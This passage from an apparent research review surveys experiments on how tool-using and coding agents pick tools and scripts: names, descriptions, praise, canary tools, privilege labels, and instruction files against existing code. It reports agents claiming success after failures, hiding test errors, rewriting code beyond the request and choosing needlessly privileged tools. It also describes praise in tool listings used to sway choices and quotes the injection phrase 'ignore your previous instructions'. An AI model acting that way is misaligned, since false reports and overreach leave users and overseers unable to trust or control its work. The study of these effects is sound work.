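| Assertive sentence | 87.5% / 10.6% | 87.2% / 0.0% | 83.5% / 4.4% | 65.1% / 18.9% |
| "Actively maintained" | 87.7% / 20.6% | 83.8% / 1.7% | 68.5% / 19.2% | 41.3% / 40.5% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 61.6% / 48.0% | 76.0% / 8.8% | 45.4% / 42.6% | 41.4% / 41.6% |
| A usage example | 50.4% / 40.6% | 50.5% / 33.7% | 57.3% / 29.5% | 50.0% / 29.0% |

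The assertive sentence worked on all ten models. The maintenance claim worked much better on the three OpenAI models than on the rest, and usage examples had more effect on most of the open models. o4-mini was influenced most, although it is trained to reason before it answers, so reasoning does not guarantee resistance to this kind of influence.

These models are old, but Wang retested the assertive sentence on two newer ones, and it raised the edited tool's share by 49 points with GPT-5.4-nano and 38 with GPT-5.4-mini. Wang's main experiment used uncheckable praise, such as calling something a world-class forecast tool. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by 44 points with nano and 43 with mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it only about as much as a single superlative, so being checkable apparently gave a claim no extra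 effect.

A discovered script can carry similar wording in its opening comment. For example, `deploy.sh` might begin with "Main deployment script. Always use this one". The comment was true when someone wrote it, but it may still sway an agent that opens the file after the script has been replaced. This is an inference from the results on tool descriptions, since none of these experiments used comments in scripts. It gives teams a reason to edit old comments when they replace a script.

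The phrase "actively maintained" is the closest these experiments come to indicating that a tool is recent, but it is only a claim about the tool. Blankenstein and colleagues also examined services' actual age. In the three models for which they report it, newer services had slightly higher shares, but the correlations with age were between −0.14 and −0.20 and none was statistically significant. These results provide little evidence on whether an agent prefers a script that someone edited last week.

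### Names against descriptions

Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the listings with random text to find out which parts Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5-turbo were using. They again measured distance as total variation, this time between a model's original shares and its shares after the change. For Gemini, scrambling all the tool and parameter descriptions moved the shares by 0.450. Scrambling only the description of each cluster's most popular tool moved them by 0.419. Random names had a smaller and less consistent effect, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the least. GPT-3.5-turbo also responded more to descriptions than to names.

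Swapping descriptions gave a more direct test, because the text stayed readable. When the most and least popular tools in a cluster traded descriptions, Gemini's shares moved by 0.338 on average. In one cluster, the two tools also traded places in popularity. In another, the swap hardly mattered, so something else about the favored tool, perhaps its name or parameters, kept it ahead.

Scrambling the tool descriptions and parameter descriptions into noise made both models concentrate their choices on particular tools more than before, even when the names were random too. A model can still have a strong preference with almost no meaningful information about the tools, and that preference may have no basis that a person would recognize.

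The same study used seven features to predict each tool's share, including its age, the length of its description and how closely that description matched the requests. The match between the request and the description of the specific service was the best predictor for some models, with a correlation of 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini. For GPT-4.1 mini it was only 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. All seven features together explained 39% of the variation for ToolLLaMA and 14% for GPT-4.1 mini. Seven random features would also explain about 14% of the variation among 50 tools on average, so the GPT-4.1 mini result is no evidence that the features matter. The swaps and scrambles are better evidence for the role of descriptions than this regression.

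The ranking is similar for the newer models, with an addition. Li and colleagues changed one part of a listing at a time across five tasks, then used a statistical model to separate the effect of each change from that of position. This gave one estimate per part for each combination of task and language model, except where the choices were too lopsided for the statistical model to produce one.

| Part of the listing | What changed | Estimates clearly different from zero |
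|---|---|---|
| Tool name | A common name or a less common one | 6 of 29 |
| Server name | A common name or a less common one | 19 of 29 |
| Description | With or without an explanation of the inputs or results | 21 of 30 |
| Parameters | A common form or a less common one | 23 of 28 |

All 21 clear effects of descriptions favored the fuller version. Parameters had the largest effects. Among the clear results, the median parameter change shifted the odds between two tools in the same position by a factor of about 46, compared with about 4 for the server name. Renaming an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut the tool's share to between 1% and 10%, whereas renaming it to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The requests contained email addresses, so `recipient_id` probably made the tool appear to fit the task less well by suggesting that it needed a value the models didn't have.

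In most comparisons, the models showed no reliable preference between a common tool name and a rarer one, and took whichever tool came first. All six clear effects of tool names favored the more common name, as Reason's frequency gambling would predict. Common here means common among published tools for the task, which only roughly approximates how often the name appeared in a model's training data.

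### Whether training exposure creates a preference

Popular tools may also have better descriptions, so correlations can't show whether a model favors a tool because it saw the tool often in training. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues generated about 3.5 million tokens of articles, release notes and how-to guides that kept mentioning one language-detection service, and trained Qwen3-8B further on them. They then reran the original requests with the same five services.

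The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.006 to 0.122 after a third of the training text. The rest of the text raised it only to 0.128, still below an even share of 0.2. The prompt hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that exposure alone can raise a preference. The experiment covers only one model and one service. The training text repeated both the service's name and its description, so the results don't show which of them the model had learned to favor.

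Training on particular tools may create a stronger habit than reading about them. *ToolAnchor* (2026) gave three new image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained to do research with text tools, and compared it with two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B, on 100 tasks. The general-purpose models readily used the new tools, while Tongyi still relied mostly on the old ones. The new tools did things the old ones couldn't, so Tongyi's habit was a disadvantage. But the three models differ in many ways besides their training on tools, so this is weaker evidence that training causes the habit than the experiment with extra training is.

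This makes it plausible that a model already has some preference for a root-level `deploy.sh` before it sees the example repository, but we don't know how strong that preference is. Public code contains very many files with that name. However, ordinary training spreads its examples over a vast number of subjects, while the 3.5 million tokens were all about one service.

### Whether agents return to a tool they have already used

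The experiments described so far start each request afresh, but a coding agent is usually partway through a session. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) examines whether agents return to tools that worked earlier in a session. In each of the main test's 90 turns, the agent must find a time for a meeting. It has three groups of five equivalent lookup tools, but only one group works at any time. Which group works can change after turns 15, 40 and 65, and the agent learns of a change only when its calls start to fail.

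Ye ran the test on MiMo-V2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5, with fewer runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The hardest case was when both groups that had worked before failed and only a new one worked.

| Model | Turns in which the agent never tried the working group | Turns completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 39% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 66% |
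| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 99% |

In one logged run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried two tools from its usual group, noted "All failed", and drafted the email anyway with times from a different tool. It did this in all 25 turns after the change and never tried another group.

GPT-5.5 usually found the working group but favored it more if it had also worked earlier in the session. It sent that group about half of its lookup calls in that case, and a quarter otherwise. The gap remained after Ye changed which group played which role, so the tools' wording doesn't explain it. In a small follow-up, an explicit message that a tool was temporarily unavailable barely helped. An instruction to reuse whatever had just succeeded and switch after a failure helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro a lot, but helped the two weaker models very little.

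The pattern also appeared in pi, an open-source coding agent, though with only four runs per model. In about three quarters of the turns after each change to a new group, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never tried the working group there. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which changes some commands partway through a task, provides similar evidence. Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 3.67 calls per task to commands that no longer worked, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33, and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93.

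Going back to a tool that worked last time is often sensible, and in these tests it's wrong only because the experimenter changed something. The example repository is harder in one respect, because an agent that has spent an hour deploying to staging with `tools/quick_deploy.sh` can use the same script for production without seeing an error. None of these experiments covers that case. Testing it would take two tools that both keep working, with the experimenter randomly choosing which one the agent uses first.

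*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a repeat would be likely. The paper studies how agents call a tool rather than which tool they choose, and tests six models: Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.8-Flash, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests`, and the tool's definition shows the new name. On the next request, the agent writes `attendees` again. The service accepts the call but stores a meeting without participants, and the agent reports success.

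Across changes like this one, where the current definition showed the new form, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 49% of tasks, while agents new to the task nearly always succeeded. Much of the difference came from whether agents checked before acting. When only the documentation gave the field names, newcomers always searched it before their first attempt, but agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs in any condition. If this carries over to scripts, an agent that has already deployed in a session is much less likely to open `docs/RELEASING.md` before it deploys again.

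Two related findings concern the order of tool calls and the settings agents choose, rather than the choice between equivalent tools. *AutoTool* (2025) uses "tool usage inertia" for the way one tool call predicts the next, which is closer to Norman's capture errors. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that personal preferences stored in an agent's memory, such as a dislike of waiting, can affect the settings it chooses for unrelated professional tasks. In scenarios built to provoke the effect, eight models degraded 38% to 83% of the critical settings, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored memories were neutral.

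### From tool menus to file names

In a tool menu, a tool's name usually influences an agent's choice less than its description and parameters do. A directory listing shows little besides names and locations, so it is reasonable to infer, though not established, that names matter more for discovered scripts than for declared tools. In the closest test, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled everything except the names, and Gemini's choices became more lopsided. They became about equally lopsided when the names were random too, so the names may not have been the cause.

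The names in these experiments also differed less than the names in the repository do. Li and colleagues compared common and uncommon names for tools with the same purpose, and their requests never mentioned a tool by name. A developer who types "deploy" with `deploy.sh` in view almost names the file. If models match requests to file names the way they match them to descriptions and parameters, `deploy.sh` appears to fit the task much better than `scripts/release.py`. An agent that opens the files has more text to compare, and a clear opening comment in `scripts/release.py` could outweigh its less obvious name.

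Position effects are harder to carry over, because a file listing isn't a menu of tools and an agent can run several searches that return the same files in different orders. Sort order still affects which script the agent sees first. An alphabetical listing puts `deploy.sh` ahead of anything inside `scripts`. Claude Code's name search sorts by modification time, so a recent edit could affect the choice simply by moving a file up or down the results. An experiment testing whether agents prefer newer scripts would have to shuffle the results first, or a preference for one end of the list could be mistaken for a preference for recent files.

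## Experiments with tools that look right but are wrong

Experiments with interchangeable tools can measure which tool an agent prefers, but not whether that preference would cause errors, because any of the tools will do the job. To test for errors, an experimenter can add a tool that looks suitable but is wrong for the task. If this tool differs from the right one in only one respect, a wrong call also suggests what the agent overlooked.

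### Canary tools

Anand and Chattaraj (2026) call these planted tools "canary tools" in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*. They took 12 ordinary tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases, and made six altered copies of each, one per type. The examples below come from their logs.

| Type | What is wrong with the tool | A run in which the agent called it |
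|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | Reworded copy that returns old, cached data | GPT-4.1 used `find_online` to get the latest dollar-to-yen rate |
| Parameter trap | Requires a value the agent doesn't have | Llama 3.1 8B used `get_weather_v2`, which needs an API key |
| Capability mirage | Has a description that inflates its powers | Claude Opus 4.8 used `advanced_news_search` for news of Nvidia's earnings |
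| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description omits | GPT-4.1 used `private_read_file` to read a local `notes.txt` |
| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | Llama 3.1 8B used `news_search_2023` for the latest climate summit news |
| Granularity trap | Handles only one fixed case | Claude Opus 4.8 used `get_forecast_mumbai` for a five-day forecast |

Eight models attempted 120 tasks under three conditions: with no canaries, with the canary types chosen for each task, and with all six types. Each model attempted each task three times per condition, with the tools in a different order each time, for a total of 8,640 runs. The tools returned invented but realistic results. In early runs with obvious placeholders, the stronger models noticed that the results were fake and stopped working, which made them look less susceptible than they were.

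The main measure, susceptibility, is the share of an agent's tool calls that went to canaries, averaged over tasks. An agent recovered if it called a correct tool after a canary. These are the results with the types chosen for each task:

| Model | Susceptibility | Runs with a canary call, of 360 | Recovered | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.010 | 11 | 82% | 77% |
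| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | 34 | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.041 | 25 | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.049 | 41 | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.178 | 110 | 55% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.291 | 144 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.311 | 155 | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.378 | 162 | 18% | 23% |

Susceptibility generally fell as models became more capable, but GPT-4.1 did about as badly as Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop. Anand and Chattaraj also point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, though that gap is small enough to be chance. With all six types present, five of the six hosted models became less susceptible, while Qwen3-8B's rate rose to 0.715 because it kept calling canaries.

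Agents that recovered completed the task 52% of the time, compared with 16% for those that didn't. A wrong call does little harm if it is a weather lookup and the agent then recovers. Recovery helps much less in the example repository, where `deploy.sh` has already changed production by the time the agent reconsiders.

### Inflated claims

One of the easy tasks was to convert 5 miles to kilometres, which needs only one multiplication. The right tool was `convert_units`, but GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as a tool that "solves the hardest cases with research-grade accuracy".

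The hosted models called this type of canary, the capability mirage, far more often than any other. The trap rate is the share of tasks containing a given type of canary in which the agent called the canary at least once. The last column shows whether the tool's listing disclosed the fault.

| Type | Six hosted models, average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Fault disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | 0.216 | 0.197 | 0.284 | No |
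| Prerequisite blindness | 0.094 | 0.209 | 0.181 | No |
| Granularity trap | 0.027 | 0.106 | 0.024 | Yes |
| Semantic decoy | 0.021 | 0.144 | 0.117 | Yes |
| Temporal decoy | 0.009 | 0.255 | 0.167 | Yes |
| Parameter trap | 0.008 | 0.245 | 0.292 | Yes |

The hosted models mostly avoided tools whose listings disclosed the fault. They more often chose the two types that gave little or no warning. This makes the mirage result harder to interpret, because GPT-4.1 had no evidence that `advanced_convert_units` would convert miles badly. Its choice shows that it was drawn to a boast, but not that it ignored a reason to choose differently.

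Wang also tested cases in which the praised tool was visibly weaker. When the weakness was a smaller numeric limit, praise raised the share of trials in which the model picked that tool from 0% to 75% for o4-mini, from 0% to 100% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 18% to only 28% for a Claude model. But when the praised tool lacked the coverage the task needed, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini never picked it. Praise can apparently outweigh a difference of degree, but these three models still avoided a tool that couldn't do the job.

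Anand and Chattaraj also toned down the mirages' descriptions to "optimized variant with extended precision". GPT-4.1's trap rate for mirages fell from 0.579 to 0.492. The new text still claimed an advantage and the tool names hadn't changed, so this test can't show how much of the attraction came from the names. The name's effect matters for scripts because an agent may see the "quick" in `tools/quick_deploy.sh` without reading a description.

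### Outdated dates and versions

By contrast, the hosted models chose temporal decoys, which carry markers of age, in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks, though Llama 3.1 8B chose them in about a quarter. This suggests that a capable model will usually heed a deprecation marker if the marker is in its context when it chooses a tool.

The test made this fairly easy, however, because a 2023 label is directly relevant to a request for the latest news, whereas a deployment script from 2023 may still be the approved one. The results also don't establish whether agents are drawn to high version numbers, because `get_weather_v2` required a key the agent didn't have, and a model could have avoided it for that reason.

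The larger gap concerns markers the agent may never see, unlike those in tool descriptions. If the team writes "deprecated" in a comment at the top of `deploy.sh`, the agent sees it only if it opens the file. If the script prints a warning when it runs, the agent sees the warning only after its first mistake.

Whether an agent looks for such a marker may depend on how many actions it can spare for the search. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nakayashiki (2026) in which agents inherited memories containing a superseded constraint. When the agents could use two of their six actions for verification, they rarely checked the source record. When they could use four, they checked it in 88.7% of cases.

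### Separating names from descriptions

Canaries often change a tool's name and description together, so a wrong call doesn't show which one misled the model. Older work separates the two by hiding the names. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen et al., 2024) replaced the function and parameter names in a test with random strings and left the descriptions intact. The performance of xLAM-1B-fc, a small model trained to call functions, dropped sharply, although the descriptions still contained everything it needed.

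The Hammer paper attributes models' loss of performance when function names are masked to their having learned to associate names with uses. For example, if `fetch_data` retrieved database records in training, a model may later choose a function of that name even when it does something else. Function masking replaces the names with random ones in both the training examples and the correct answers, so the model has to learn from the descriptions. The Hammer models, trained this way, lost much less performance when the names were masked. In a separate test on a small Qwen model, masking more of the examples slowed learning on the original task but improved results on a different benchmark.

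*ToolRL* (2025) later reused the method, including 1,000 of Hammer's masked examples among the 4,000 it used for reinforcement learning. But misleading descriptions can still sway a model that relies on them, as Faghih and colleagues' assertive sentence did with a later Hammer model.

Newer tests disagree about how much names matter. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compared several ways of labeling tools on two sets of tasks. On one of them, OpsDeck-24, the results were:

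| What the model saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Two-word names and descriptions | 94.4% |
| Meaningless ids and descriptions | 94.4% |
| Two-word names only | 69.4% |
| One word describing the function | 69.8% |
| One brand word | 5.8% |
| Meaningless ids only | 2.8% |

When agents could see the tools' descriptions, the names made no difference. Without descriptions, as in a directory listing, a name helped only if it indicated the tool's function. Agents are therefore likely to overlook an approved deployment script called `falcon.py` unless something else points to it.

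Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that tool names strongly affected which tool agents selected, even when agents could see accurate descriptions. In one case, they renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` and kept its description. Across the test, renaming the correct tool raised GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of wrong selections from 3.9% to 19.6%. Rewording the description instead raised it to 9.1%, and adding tools with similar names but different functions raised it to 13.6%. For Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, renaming raised the rate to between 26% and 31%. Extended reasoning might have reduced these errors, but all four models ran without it.

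The two results are compatible if the model responds to how a tool's name compares with the other tools' names. When every tool has a meaningless id, no name stands out. Qi and colleagues renamed only the correct tool, requiring the new name to share no content words with the old one, and left the other tools with familiar names such as `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`. Li and colleagues tested a much milder contrast, between common and less common names, and it rarely mattered. The example repository is closer to Qi's test, because the agent must choose between `scripts/release.py` and two scripts with "deploy" in their names.

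Some of the errors may also come from habit. Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and asked six open-weight models for a tool call ten times per request. On average, 61% to 78% of the answers to a request named the same tool. They then replaced each preferred tool with an equivalent that had a different name and a reworded description. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate was 18.3% on the fifth of requests where its habit was weakest and 79.0% on the fifth where it was strongest. When the available tool matched the habit, errors stayed at about 5% however strong the habit was, so the requests with stronger habits weren't simply harder.

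Wrong selections in this study include calls to tools that weren't on the list. In a repository, trying to run a script that doesn't exist usually just produces an error. Guessing a familiar name is more dangerous when a script with that name exists but is the wrong one, as with `deploy.sh`.

### Tools that work but exceed what the task needs

Most canaries are wrong because of what they do or require, whereas `deploy.sh` still works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) is a closer comparison. Yang, Bu and colleagues gave agents three ordinary tools and three with needlessly broad authority, all of which could complete the task. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. They rejected descriptions that made the powerful tools sound better.

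The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models then used a powerful tool in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones. GPT-5.2 did this in 53 scenarios, but it chose the powerful tool first in only five of them. In 35, two ordinary tools had already failed. Models were therefore much less drawn at first to broad authority than to the mirages' inflated claims, though the tasks differed. *FORTIS* (2026) found that models also preferred tools with fewer required arguments, even when the context supplied the values. A bare `./deploy.sh` would have this advantage over a release script that needs an environment and a version number.

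Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the same scenarios to test whether a visible label helps. They added notes such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10" to the descriptions, with and without an instruction to use the least authority necessary. As a control, other runs had notes giving an irrelevant response time. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show how the label and the instruction differed:

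| Added to the prompt | Used a powerful tool too early | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Privilege label | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |
| Response time | 42.5% | 19.5% |

In one scenario, without the label or the instruction, this model tried one ordinary tool, got the error and switched to a powerful one. With only the label, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching. With both, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. The label mainly delayed the wrong choice, and the instruction did more to prevent it. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone worked at least as well as both together at getting tasks completed without a powerful tool.

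This test favored the instruction, which told agents to retry, because every ordinary tool worked on the second call. Retrying `scripts/release.py` won't supply a missing credential, so an agent without one should stop and report the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in most scenarios, and the benchmark counted those runs as incomplete.

The least-authority rule is also easier to apply than a rule to use the tool a team has approved, because an agent can often infer from a tool's description that writing directly to a database takes more authority than using a form. None of these experiments included a policy that named the approved tool.

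## Experiments in code repositories: existing code, written rules and defaults

A direct test would put several working deployment scripts in one repository and vary their names, their ages and which one the team has approved, changing one factor at a time. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how an agent writes code, or where it looks for a file, when existing code, a written rule and the model's default preference conflict. In these experiments, unlike those with tool menus, the agent must find much of the relevant information by searching and reading.

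In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) renamed a source file, put a folder with the file's old name in its place and added near-copies as decoys, which differed from the original in small details. In one task they also hid the line that pointed to the real file, and the agent had to work out which file the program used. Eight models succeeded 28% of the time on average, ranging from 4% for GPT-4.1 to 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The code determined the right answer here, whereas a team's approval of a script may leave no trace in the code. The study also counted the files that agents opened in ordinary bug fixes. In 54% of the bugs that GPT-5 fixed, it looked at only one file. An agent that opens so few files could easily miss `docs/RELEASING.md`.

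### Defaults and existing code

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, ran 5,625 trials to separate the effects of default preferences, explicit instructions and repository precedent, which is existing code that shows how something was done before. Most of the trials used a small web service for managing tasks and projects. The agent had to add an endpoint, an address at which the service returns a single task. Zhu and colleagues chose six details of the code that could each be written in two ways, and their tests accepted both. For example, the endpoint could return a task's id as a number or as text. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI.

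With all the existing endpoints removed, the four agents had the same default for each detail and chose it in 359 of 360 runs. Each default was the most direct option, such as returning the id exactly as the database stores it. When Zhu and colleagues restored the six endpoints and made all of them use the opposite option, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For one detail, the agents used a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs without the endpoints, but in none once every endpoint used a chain of if-statements.

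A default that looks almost fixed in an empty project can therefore disappear in one with existing code. But the prompt in the precedent trials told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the result partly measures whether agents follow that instruction, which the request "deploy the new version" doesn't include.

Existing code had less influence in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026). In one condition, existing modules used the better practice on ten points, such as counting money in whole cents, but no document stated any rule. Agents followed the better practice in only 33% of 1,065 decisions. Mohammadi and colleagues mention no instruction to follow existing conventions, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies, though the tasks also differed.

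Some defaults also persist when the agent has information that contradicts them. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed 5, 10 or 19 symbols in Pydantic, a Python library that models already use well, and gave agents the new names. Agents used only the new name for 30% of the symbols when five had changed, and for 18% when ten had. Otherwise they wrote the old name, mixed the two, or sometimes invented a third. This behavior is closer to a strong habit than the choice between a number and text is.

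### Which existing code agents follow

Existing code often contains more than one precedent. Zhu and colleagues picked one option for each detail, then varied how many files used it and whether those files handled tasks, as the new endpoint did, or projects. For five details they picked an option that agents didn't choose by default, and for the sixth they picked the default, a lookup table. The results table shows how often agents adopted the picked option, across all six details and four agents.

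| Files using the option | Task files | Project files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

In each column, the other group of files kept the opposite option. Three project files therefore had less influence than one task file. In all 45 of Sonnet's runs where some project files returned ids as text, those files were in its context, and 22 transcripts discussed the inconsistency, so agents had not simply failed to read the project files.

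The task files were both closer to the new endpoint in the repository and more closely related to it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The same ambiguity arises with the deployment script `deploy.sh`, which is in the folder where the agent starts and has a name that matches the request.

The number of examples didn't fully explain their influence. Zhu and colleagues kept the number at two and changed only which of the three task files contained them. These are the runs, out of 15, in which the agent followed the examples:

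| Agent and detail | Create and update | Create and list | Update and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, ids as text | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, ids as text | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, capital letters in field names | 0 | 11 | 9 |

Moving the examples shifted adoption from 0% to 100% for GPT-6 Sol but had no reliable effect for Opus. With Sonnet, one example in the list file led to adoption in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in the other files led to no adoption. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file mattered so much. One possible reason is that listing tasks was the only existing operation that, like the new endpoint, only reads data. Agents may therefore have copied the example that most resembled the job, much as Reason's similarity matching would predict.

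If the same pattern holds for commands, `make deploy` would be a strong precedent. It is only one line, but it shows how someone previously did what the developer is asking for. Nothing in the code shows anyone using `scripts/release.py`.

### Written rules against existing code

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether guidance in the request could override precedent. All six endpoints used one option, and the guidance called for the other through a written rule, a short code example, or both. The rule stated that it took precedence over the existing code. Each cell gives the number of runs, out of 15, in which the agent used the requested option and its code passed the tests.

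| Guidance | Sonnet 4.6, ids | GPT-6 Sol, ids | Sonnet 4.6, response format | GPT-6 Sol, response format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written rule | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Code example | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The rule worked in 59 of 60 runs and the example in 38. GPT-6 Sol followed either, but Sonnet often treated the example as one more precedent and followed the existing code. A separate experiment put the rule either in the request or in the instruction file, and it worked in all 60 runs each way. In four open-source projects, adding a rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

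These rules were explicitly marked as taking priority, unlike many lines in instruction files. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a simpler conflict, in which a file called `STYLE.md` listed ten rules and the existing code contradicted either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, agents followed `STYLE.md` wherever it conflicted with the code.

The researchers reversed some of the conflicts, so that `STYLE.md` required the worse practice and the code showed the better one, to rule out the possibility that agents were just writing good code that happened to match a good standard. Agents still followed the document. They calculated money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the surrounding code used whole cents. In a related comparison, agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard,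 and 0% when the standard called for the worse form.

Xu and Wu tested the same conflict in instruction files. Each of their 40 projects involved four or five choices, drawn from 16 kinds, such as whether to print messages or send them to a log. Each option was the written rule in some projects, so a model's default couldn't explain the overall result. They did 320 runs, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. In the half of the runs without added guidance, 90.1% of choices matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the code.

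Claude Code usually pointed out the conflict and then followed the file anyway. In one reply, it described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md. But for choices about money and configuration, it followed the file less than half the time. Codex CLI went well beyond the request in 20 of its 80 runs, rewriting existing code to match the file. In 17 of those runs, the project's original tests then failed.

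In the other 160 runs, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices matching the code rose to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

These results also suggest that recently seen text does not generally have more influence, since the instruction file prevailed even though the agent received it before opening any code. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise found that a required value worked equally well whether it was beside the instruction that used it or 128,000 characters away. Recent use of a tool may still matter, because it also adds an example of success. None of these experiments varied when a file was last changed.

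### Instruction files that name an old path

A coding convention is only loosely comparable to the name of a script. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case, in which lines in real instruction files still named a path after the code had moved. They found three such lines in active open-source projects: a test command, a procedure for adding a component, and the location of some code.

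They planted small bugs in the projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them, using Claude Code. Each of the 22 tasks ran with the line left stale, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total. The table shows the runs in which an agent used the old path.

| Instruction | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
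| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents' use of the old path depended largely on whether the task required what the line described. Every bug fix in the first project ended with running tests, so agents needed the test command. No task needed the file named in the location line. For the procedure, the wording of the bug report also mattered. When the report mentioned only the general area, Haiku used the old folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19. When it named the faulty function, those figures fell to 4 and 12. This resembles what Reason's idea of under-specification predicts, since the more precise request gave the agent another place to start.

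Agents seldom said where the old path had come from. In the 133 runs that used one, they mentioned the instruction file only twice before using it. They usually recovered, most often by searching the repository, and fixed the bug in nearly every run. None corrected the instruction file, and they identified the outdated path in only 21 of the 133 final replies. The old test command found no tests, but agents had shortened its output in a way that hid the error code, so the failure could look like a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix tested nothing.

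An outdated script name would probably be harder to detect than an outdated path. The old paths in these projects no longer existed, so agents eventually got an empty result or an error. If an instruction file still recommended `deploy.sh`, the command would work, so no error would alert the agent.

After the line naming the old folder was removed, agents still tried the folder in 20 of 80 runs, because they guessed its name from the structure of the code. Deleting a line that recommends `deploy.sh` would likewise leave the script in the root, where agents could still pick it because of its name. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an out-of-date convention file over leaving it in place. The figures here agree with that, but correcting the line worked better than deleting it.

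### The instruction hierarchy

Agents follow a written rule even when they can see that the code conflicts with it. Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024. Developers train models to rank text by its source, with system and user messages above the output of tools. This protects against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains text meant to redirect the agent. If a page includes the words "ignore your previous instructions", the model should treat them as information about the page.

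The harness places an instruction file in a user message, so its contents rank as instructions, including lines that may have begun as descriptions of the code. The model sees existing code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. According to Xu and Wu, an outdated line in the instruction file therefore keeps the authority of an instruction, while the code that contradicts it has the lower rank of tool output.

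As expected from their argument, agents followed the file even after noticing the conflict, and the outcome reversed when another instruction gave the code precedence.

A small experiment in *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some indirect support. It tested nine older models on four conflicts between rules put in different places. System prompts, project instruction files and user requests tied for the most influence, ahead of the descriptions of tools and skills. So where a rule appears can matter. But the tie doesn't fit a strict hierarchy, which would put system prompts above user requests, and the experiment didn't include existing code that the agent reads for itself.

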